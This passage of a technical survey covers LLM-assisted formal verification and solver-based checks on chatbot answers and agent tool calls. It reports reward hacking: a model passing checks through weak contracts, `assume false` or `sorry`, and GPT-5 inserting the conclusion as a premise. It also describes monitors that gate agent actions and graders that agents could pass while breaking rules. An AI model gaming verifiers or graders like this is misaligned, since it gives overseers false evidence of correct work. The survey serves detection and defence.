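  r := [];
}
```

The function ignores its input and returns an empty list. Dafny accepts it, because an empty list has no two elements in the wrong order. Requiring the output to be as long as the input does not help much, since a list of zeros would then pass. The contract also has to require that the output contains the same elements, each the same number of times:

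```
  ensures multiset(r) == multiset(a)
```

With this line, Dafny rejects the empty list, and a = [7] is a counterexample.

Contradictory preconditions have a more drastic effect. If a function requires a strictly increasing list that contains some number twice, no input qualifies, and Dafny can prove any postcondition because anything follows from inconsistent premises. Verified code can never call such a function, because the caller would have to prove the precondition. But benchmark functions often have no caller, and unverified code can call a function without proving its precondition.

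A language model can also leave out part of the proof. Dafny's `assume` statement makes the verifier accept a claim without proof, and after `assume false` it accepts every later condition. Other annotations mark a lemma as an axiom or switch off verification for a function. Lean's `sorry` stands in for a missing proof. These features are useful while a proof is unfinished, but a checker has to make sure that none remain at the end.

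Contracts usually omit some requirements, such as limits on running time. Li and colleagues found that agents could meet the specifications in Verina and AlgoVeri with programs that take exponential time. They added an English instruction about the expected algorithm to each task and counted a solution only if it followed the instruction.

Experienced people make such mistakes too. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) cites IronFleet, a distributed system verified in Dafny, whose specification did not require it to carry out each request exactly once. Other researchers disabled the code that removes duplicate requests with a small patch, and Dafny still accepted the program.

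### How often specifications are too weak

Silva and colleagues call a specification weak if it allows two different outputs for some input, and strong if it allows exactly one for every input. Their tool, DafnyCert, looks for evidence that a specification is weak or strong and saves it in a file that Dafny can recheck.

To prove that a specification is strong, the tool writes a test program that calls the function twice with the same input and asserts that the results are equal. Dafny reasons about a call using only the function's contract, so it can prove the assertion only if the contract determines the output. For the sorting function, the contract "the output is sorted" fails the test because it allows both [] and [1] for the same input. With the second condition, the assertion is true, but Dafny may need a lemma to prove it.

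If the proof fails, DafnyCert looks for a second program that meets the same contract. It makes small changes to the original, or replaces the whole body with a trivial answer, and keeps the versions that Dafny accepts. It then runs these versions and the original on about 200 inputs. If any version's output differs from the original's on the same input, that proves the specification is weak.

One task is to compute how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is longer than a given distance. For a ladder with one rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the answer is 462. The benchmark's contract for this task, which was labelled as strong, requires only that the result is not negative, so a program that always returns 0 passes.

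Silva and colleagues applied the method to 3,910 Dafny functions from two benchmarks. The tool settled 3,570 of them automatically, and the researchers supplied evidence for the rest in the same format. They found 3,323 weak specifications. This total is a poor guide to how common weak specifications are in ordinary use, because the larger benchmark was built by asking a language model for one strong and one weak specification per problem.

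Of the roughly 359 single-function files labeled "strong" in the larger benchmark, 252 (70.2%) turned out to have weak specifications. In the smaller benchmark, where people had assigned the labels, the figure was 19 of 185 (about 10%). The 70.2% may overestimate how often a language model fails, because the study left out programs that Dafny could not verify, and weak specifications are easier to verify.

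A strong specification can still be wrong. A contract that requires descending order determines the output completely, but it is wrong for a user who wants ascending order. When a task has several right answers, such as finding any one of the shortest routes between two places, a good contract is weak by this definition.

### Testing specifications against wrong answers

When a reference program exists, researchers can test a specification's meaning directly by checking that the specification accepts the program's outputs and rejects wrong ones. It is hard to find wrong outputs that a flawed specification might accept, since even a poor specification for sorting rejects an unsorted output such as [3, 1, 2].

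In *VeriScale*, Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026) had one language model attack specifications that others had written. The model wrote programs that met a specification but returned wrong outputs. The researchers added those outputs to the Verina benchmark, raising the average number of wrong outputs per task from about 13 to 1,114.

GPT-5.5's score for writing specifications then fell from 68.8% to 44.4%, or from 130 to 84 of the 189 tasks. Its score for writing code, also checked with many more tests, fell from 96.8% to 86.2%. GPT-5.5 was therefore much better at writing programs than at stating what they should do. If it wrote both and a verifier accepted the result, the proof would often be about the wrong specification. Verina uses Lean, but Z3 would not catch these errors either, because they are in the specification that the proof starts from.

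Li and colleagues used a similar filter for Lean4Commit0. They changed the original libraries in ways that altered their behaviour, and the specifications rejected 98.6% of the changed versions. They also used a language model to look for conditions that were trivial or unrelated to the function. The attacks in VeriScale suggest that random changes are easier to reject than deliberate ones, so 98.6% probably overstates how reliably the specifications reject incorrect code.

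Clover, which Sun and colleagues introduced in 2023, checks whether code, a contract and an English description agree by having a language model reconstruct one from another. It needs no reference program. If the language model cannot recover an equivalent contract from the English description, for example, Clover rejects all three. In a test on about 60 textbook programs and altered versions of them, Clover with GPT-4 accepted up to 87% of the correct examples and none of the incorrect ones. As with repeated translations of a rule, agreement is weaker evidence if the language model makes the same mistake each time.

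Contradictory preconditions and missing proofs are easier to detect. To look for a contradiction, DafnyCert adds `assert false` to the end of its test program. If Dafny can prove it, the premises are inconsistent and the tool rejects the specification. If Dafny can't prove it, the premises may still be inconsistent, because Z3 may have returned "unknown". The tool also searches for statements that Dafny would accept without proof, and compares the function and contract with the originals byte by byte. That comparison would catch a language model that added the conclusion as a premise, as GPT-5 did in Kim and colleagues' experiment with Lean.

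These checks matter even more when the verifier provides the reward in training, because a weak contract is the easiest way to earn it. Re:Form, a 2025 project by Yan and colleagues, trained small language models to write Dafny contracts. It rewarded acceptance by Dafny and also rewarded contracts that were at least as strong as a reference. A solver can test this by checking whether the new contract's postcondition implies the reference's. The method needs good references, but DafnyCert's results show that a benchmark's label is not enough to identify them.

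### Proofs about existing software

When the code already exists, a language model cannot satisfy a weak contract by writing a trivial program, so a weak contract only limits what the proof establishes. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a large project to verify existing code, carried out with the company Theorem. Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs are in Rocq, an interactive prover formerly called Coq, and do not depend on Z3.

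The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software. Each has one or more entry points, which are small programs that pass arbitrary bytes to the library. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the project covered 239 entry points. The claim is that each program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, on every input under 64 megabytes.

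Using the fuzzing programs as specifications saved people from writing new specifications. *Pre-QED* (2026), which calls the method OSS-Verify, notes that many fuzzing programs test for more than crashes. For example, one may compress the input, decompress it and assert that the result matches the original. A proof then shows that they match for every input within the limit. If the program has no such assertion, a library could return wrong answers for every input and still pass.

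*Pre-QED* also argues that programs written for fuzzing may not suit verification. The people who wrote them wanted to reach as much code as possible with random inputs, and had no reason to describe everything the library should do. The proofs also rely on a formal description of RISC-V processors and single-threaded Linux programs. They do not cover libraries that load at run time or faulty hardware. Most computers do not use RISC-V processors, so the compiled code that Claude verified usually differs from the code that people run.

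The failed proofs led Claude to hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and it wrote fixes for them, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. The proofs total about 180 million lines, typically 600,000 for a program of 18,000 instructions.

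A separate part of the study did use Z3, through Verus. Claude wrote an interpreter for a subset of Python in Rust, with a proof that it follows a formal description of CPython, the standard version of Python. To test the description, the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs in both the interpreter and CPython. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases. About 850 programs behaved differently, and OpenNET reports that these were known edge cases. The test was necessary because Verus checks the interpreter only against the description, and nobody has proved that the description matches CPython's C code.

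*Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) dealt with the same gap by testing before proving. Agents using Claude Opus 5.5 translated CPython's functions into Lean line by line, including C's integer wraparound. They tested each translation against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs, and a second agent reviewed the work. By November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed, about 16% of CPython. The work led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for bugs that can crash Python or corrupt its memory.

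Google DeepMind removed the need for a copy by proving statements about machine code directly. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes proofs about the library behind the messaging app Signal, showing, for instance, that someone who steals a user's current keys cannot read earlier messages. People guided the agent that wrote the specifications, and other agents then produced 6.5 million lines of Lean proof without help. To trust the result, a reader has to examine about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description, and Lean checks the rest.

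### Z3-backed verifiers compared with Lean and Rocq

The largest of these projects all used Lean or Rocq, even though language models have had more success with Z3-backed tools on small tasks. The vericoding figures overstate the difference, because the tasks were not the same in each language. AlgoVeri is a fairer comparison because it uses the same 77 algorithms, with equivalent contracts, in three languages. When Zhao and colleagues introduced it in February 2026, Gemini 3 Flash solved 40.3% in Dafny, 24.7% in Verus and 7.8% in Lean. Z3 fills in many small steps that a Lean user has to write out or find a command for. Verus also uses Z3, but its programs have to follow Rust's strict memory rules.

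Later that year, P³ solved 48.1% of the same algorithms in Lean. It used a stronger language model and a larger budget, so comparing the two results does not isolate the effect of either change. Still, the results show that language models can now do much of the work that people once needed Z3 for.

Lean also gives an agent more information when a proof fails. It displays what remains to be proved at each point, whereas a time-out from Z3 may not show which step is missing. Renaming a variable consistently can cause a time-out in Z3, but not in a proof that Lean has already accepted. Updates to Lean or its libraries can still break a proof.

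Developers most often argue for Lean and Rocq on grounds of trust. Like Isabelle, both check every step of a finished proof with a small trusted program, the kernel. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it therefore does not matter if a language model writes nonsense, since the checker will reject an invalid proof and the agent can try again. This argument is weaker for Dafny and Verus. Their users normally accept Z3's "unsat" without a certificate, so they must trust the whole solver and the program that generates the verification conditions. An agent that tries thousands of variants of a proof also has more chances than a person to hit a soundness bug.

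Leonardo de Moura, one of Z3's two original developers, started Lean in 2013. He and his co-authors presented it in 2015 as a way to combine automated and interactive proving. Automated methods would do the routine work, the user could step in where they failed, and the kernel would check the complete proof. In 2025 he added a command called `grind`, which uses congruence closure and E-matching much as Z3 does but produces a proof for the kernel to check, so users don't have to trust the automation.

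A small kernel does not protect the parts of a program outside the proof. One tester used Claude to run lean-zip, a file compression program verified in Lean, on many inputs. The program's own code had no memory errors in 105 million runs, according to the report quoted in jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026). But the tester found two bugs elsewhere. One was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. The other was in the unverified part that reads the headers of ZIP files. kirancodes.me's *log who watches the watchers* explains that a 156-byte file could claim to contain several exabytes of data, and the program crashed when it tried to reserve that much memory.

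Verifying compiled code removes the need to trust the compiler, and also covers the runtime if it is part of the verified file. Leip (2026) adds in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that a processor is easier to describe completely than a programming language. However, proofs about individual instructions are very long. The Rocq proofs in the Anthropic study have more than 30 lines per instruction, compared with about four lines of Dafny specification and proof per line of code for Amazon's authorization engine.

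Proof length used to settle the choice in favour of Z3, because people had to write the proofs. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, largely on its own. Nobody needs to read those lines to trust the theorem, but the computation costs money, and *Pre-QED* lists the cost of generating proofs among the main things to reduce. Some projects also need people to steer the work. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes an earlier version of Claude that could complete complex steps in Lean but still needed an expert to manage the project.

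There is little direct evidence of how much labour this saves. The blockchain company Category Labs spent four person-weeks in July 2025 proving in Rocq that any transaction the network accepts can pay its fees. Its engineers guess in category.xyz's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* that agents would now cut this to less than one person-week. With either kind of tool, people would still need to spend time choosing the property and making sure that the formal statement matches it.

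## Deployed checks on the answers and actions of language models

Companies that use chatbots often already have a written specification, such as a refund policy or a staff handbook. AWS sells a service, Automated Reasoning checks, that turns such a document into formulas and checks a language model's answers against them. AWS released a preview in December 2024 and the full version in August 2025. *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024) says the service helps to provide "a verifiable proof" that an answer is accurate, and *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) describes "mathematically rigorous guarantees". Both claims depend on language models having translated the document and the answer correctly.

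### From a policy document to a verdict

The customer uploads a document, and a language model extracts variables and rules from it. A variable can be true or false, a whole number, a decimal, or one of a fixed list of options. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives the example of a rule that full-time employees with more than 12 months of service can take parental leave. The customer can then inspect the rules, test them on sample questions and correct them.

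When the chatbot answers a question, several language models independently translate the exchange into premises and a claim. A solver compares the translations, and by default all of them must agree. VERGE also compares translations, but the AWS service uses different language models, which are less likely to repeat each other's mistakes. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, define the possible results as follows:

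| Result | What leads to it |
|---|---|
| Impossible | The rules and premises together are unsat |
| Invalid | The rules, premises and claim together are unsat |
| Valid | The rules, premises and negated claim together are unsat |
| Satisfiable | Both the claim and its negation are sat with the rules and premises |
| Ambiguous translation | Too few of the translations agree |
| No translation | The rules have no variables for the text |
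| Too complex | The text or its translation exceeds a size limit |

The service tests for "impossible" first, so inconsistent premises cannot make a claim appear valid. If an answer contains several claims, the service gives the whole answer the worst result among them.

Here are the queries for the parental-leave rule, for employees with 18 and 3 months of service:

```
(declare-const isFullTime Bool)
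(declare-const tenureMonths Int)
(declare-const eligible Bool)
(assert (=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12)) eligible))

(push 1)
(assert (and isFullTime (= tenureMonths 18)))
(check-sat)                        ; sat, so not "impossible"
(assert (not eligible))
(check-sat)                        ; unsat, so "eligible" is valid
(pop 1)

(push 1)
(assert (and isFullTime (= tenureMonths 3)))
(push 1)
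(assert eligible)
(check-sat)                        ; sat
(pop 1)
(assert (not eligible))
(check-sat)                        ; sat, so "satisfiable"
(pop 1)
```

The customer needs a second rule, that nobody else is eligible, to get "invalid" for the second claim, because the first rule covers only who can take leave, not who can't. A person would expect the claim to be invalid without the second rule, and An and colleagues use a very similar claim as their example of an invalid answer.

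"Satisfiable" results can also reveal a condition the chatbot missed. An and colleagues give the example of a park that charges $37.50 in the low season, plus 10% tax. Seniors get a 40% discount but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors can buy $1 credits for 60 cents each, but using them limits the discount to 25%. A chatbot tells a senior with $35.40 that this is not enough. The price is $35.75 without credits, but it falls to $35.34 with 15 credits. The solver returns one scenario for each case, and a language model can use them to correct the answer. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both accepted the chatbot's answer because they assumed that the smaller discount would make credits a bad deal.

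AWS does not say whether the service uses Z3. In its documentation, AWS refers only to "SMT solvers", and An and colleagues write "an SMT solver". The rules are in SMT-LIB, but other solvers also accept that format, and AWS's policy checker, Zelkova, runs several solvers at once. The results below are therefore evidence about using an SMT solver in this way, not about Z3 in particular.

### What "99% soundness" means

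Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) claimed more than 99% soundness in the first version of the same paper. Soundness here is a statistical measure, the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals, so a service that approved nothing would score 100%.

For the test, An and colleagues started from a public set of questions about 59 documents. They left some correct answers unchanged and made others incorrect, for instance by removing a necessary condition. This gave 377 correct and 186 incorrect examples. They ran each one three times, for 1,689 decisions in all.

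| Method | Wrong answers approved, of 558 | Correct answers approved, of 1,131 | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS service, three translations must agree | 10 | 169 | 99.4% |
| AWS service, one translation | 27 | 317 | 98.4% |
| Three language-model judges must agree | 30 | 366 | 98.2% |
| LINC, an earlier system with a different prover | 1 | 75 | 99.9% |
| SelfCheckGPT, which compares several answers | 118 | 976 | 93.0% |

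The service missed 1.8% of the wrong answers. Of the 179 answers it approved, 10 (5.6%) were wrong. The 0.6% figure is the share of all requests that led to a wrong approval. An and colleagues chose this measure because customers wanted to know that rate. The rate depends on how often the chatbot answers wrongly.

The service approved few wrong answers, but it also approved only 14.9% of the correct ones, and 64% of the answers it did not approve were correct. Its few wrong approvals therefore do not show that it is good at telling right answers from wrong ones. A company that blocked every answer without a "valid" result would block most of its chatbot's correct answers. An and colleagues accept this for regulated industries, where staff can review the unapproved answers.

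With a single translation, the service did about as well as three language-model judges without a solver. Most of its advantage in this test came from requiring three translations to agree. The judges' soundness rose to 98.9% when they received the extracted rules instead of the document, so writing the policy as explicit rules seems to help even without a solver.

An and colleagues note that their altered answers may not resemble the mistakes that language models actually make. They have not published the altered test set, so outsiders cannot repeat the test. However, the test used extracted rules that nobody had corrected, and customers can get better results by correcting theirs. In a case study of Ryanair's refund policy, several hours of corrections raised the number of correct answers approved from 11 to 20 out of 44 and reduced wrong approvals from 2 to 0 out of 18. This test was small,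 and the researchers had already used about two thirds of its questions while correcting the rules.

One of the researchers' corrections was to how the language model had translated an exception. The policy first says that passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated get no refund, but later says that passengers who were denied boarding get one. The model had turned these statements into two rules that contradicted each other for any passenger denied boarding. When asked about such a passenger, the service returned "impossible" and listed both rules, which showed the researchers what to fix.

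The service's feedback can also help a language model revise its answers. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of "valid" answers from 9% to 46%. The service itself judged the revised answers, so these figures do not measure how many were correct.

### The limits in AWS's documentation

A "valid" result covers only the parts of an answer that the rules have variables for. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who claims, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". If the rules have no variable for fake notes, the service may find the claim valid. The service reports the parts it could not translate, but the customer's software has to check for them.

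The same software must handle bad answers, because the service only reports results and never blocks anything. The service also doesn't protect against prompt injection, in which someone manipulates a language model with instructions hidden in a text. It supports only US English and limits each uploaded document to 50,000 characters. Exponents and other non-linear arithmetic can cause a time-out or a "too complex" result. An and colleagues measured an average delay of 5 to 15 seconds per answer, which is long for a live chat.

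AWS also warns that translation depends heavily on how the customer describes each variable. If the description of `tenureMonths` omits the conversion from years to months, translating "I've been here for 2 years" may give the variable the wrong value or none.

*Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents* (Winston, Winston and Just, 2026) reports a rare outside test of the rule extraction. The AWS service turned a 1,242-word airline policy into about 600 lines of rules. A language-model judge estimated that these covered about 95% of the policy, but many were too weak. For example, one rule allowed customers to cancel within 24 hours of booking, but no rule prohibited later cancellations, which is the same gap as in the parental-leave example. The researchers had to add instructions and correct the rules by hand before they could use them.

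### Checking an action before it runs

Winston and colleagues wanted to apply the rules to an agent, a language model that can act by calling software tools, such as one that cancels a booking. A wrong action may be harder to undo than a wrong answer, so their prototype uses Z3 to check each proposed tool call before it runs.

Such checks suit Z3 when there are finitely many rules and every value is a truth value, an option from a list or a number within fixed limits. These formulas are decidable because they have finitely many cases. Free text is much harder to control. *Emergent Formal Verification* (Untila, 2026) presents a prototype that uses Z3 to look for tool inputs containing a forbidden command. If a tool accepts any text, Z3 immediately finds an input that contains the command. A tool that accepts only options from a list can avoid this problem. The prototype correctly classified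 all 18 tool definitions in its developer's own test, but it matches keywords and does not analyse what a tool does.

*Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* (2026) measures how well Z3 handles bounded values in medical rules. It uses 832 small sets of rules written for the study, 612 of which violated a safety requirement. Z3 found every violation with no false alarms, in about 3 milliseconds each. A leading language model also found them all but took 5.9 seconds each. A thousand random tests per set missed 43 violations, mostly ones that occur only when many conditions coincide.

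The researchers also encoded a published guideline on fevers in infants. Z3 proved that no high-risk infant is sent home under the correct version. When they left out one blood test, Z3 found a case in which a 22-day-old would be discharged despite an abnormal result. The guideline has only 1,696 combinations of age and test results, so a simple program could have tried them all, but Z3 becomes more useful as the number of combinations grows.

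### Prototypes for agents

Winston and colleagues tested their prototype on 50 simulated airline tasks. GPT-4.1 acted as the agent, and GPT-4o read the relevant facts from the conversation and passed them to Z3. The prototype allowed a call if the facts, the rules and permission for the call were satisfiable together. The share of the agent's data-changing calls that were wrong fell from about half without the check to 29% with it. The agent also made slightly fewer correct calls, and its overall success rate hardly changed.

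Weak rules are more dangerous here than in AWS's service. If no rule prohibits a late cancellation, the AWS service returns "satisfiable", which is not an approval, whereas the prototype treats "sat" as permission and lets the cancellation go ahead. A stricter design would run a call only if the rules imply that it is permitted. *VeriTool*, a small open-source prototype, permits a call on "unsat" and blocks it on "sat".

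Some rules concern the order of actions. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a prototype that can require an agent to confirm a customer's identity before it looks up an order. Before each call, Z3 checks whether the calls so far, plus the new one, could still be part of a sequence that follows all the rules. Looking up an order too early fails this check because no later call can undo the violation. A call that opens a file passes even if the agent must close the file later, but Agent-C does not let the agent finish normally until it has done so. The formulas for these checks have quantifiers over future steps, so they can be harder to solve than formulas for rules about a single call. Agent-C gives Z3 two minutes and rejects the call unless Z3 returns "sat".

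On simulated retail and airline tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules 77.4% of the time without Agent-C and 100% with it. The share of tasks it completed within the rules rose from 71.8% to 75.2%, and GPT-5's share rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. The completion rate is more informative than the rule-following rate, because any system that blocks every violation of its own rules will score 100% on rule-following.

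Blocking a call can leave an agent stuck halfway through a task. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that addresses this by having the agent write a complete plan first. Dafny, which relies on Z3, checks that the plan follows the rules and cannot get stuck. For example, it rejects a plan to cancel a booking without first checking whether the customer has already flown. While the plan runs, a monitor checks each call against the rules. If it blocks a call, the agent can return to the plan to find another way forward.

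In tests with four language models on 207 tasks, Soteria followed the rules every time, again largely by design. It also completed 1.7 times as many tasks on average as the best competing method. This supports the idea that planning ahead helps, though the figures come from Soteria's developers and the tasks were simulated.

A program can often check an agent's call without a solver, because the inputs are known when the call is about to run and the program can evaluate the rules directly. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that turns written policies into such programs and checks the programs by comparing names. In the airline rules, this check found eight conditions that referred to inputs the tool did not have and would have blocked the tool permanently. In another set of rules, the same kind of mistake let forbidden calls through. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes using Lean to check tool calls.

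The tests used to grade agents can also contain mistakes. *MANTRA* (2026) describes a way to find them by using Z3 to search for a sequence of calls that passes a test but breaks the rules of the simulated business. Any such sequence shows that the test is inconsistent with the rules, so an agent could break them and still get a good grade.

*Prove It Part 2* (Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues, 2026), an article for AWS customers, says that automated reasoning controls agents' actions "with full coverage". That can only mean coverage of the written rules. For Soteria, He and colleagues went through each policy clause by clause to make sure there was a rule for every requirement on actions that change data, provided a violation would show in the record of tool calls. The rules can't catch an agent that misleads a customer without calling a tool, because that record contains no trace of it.
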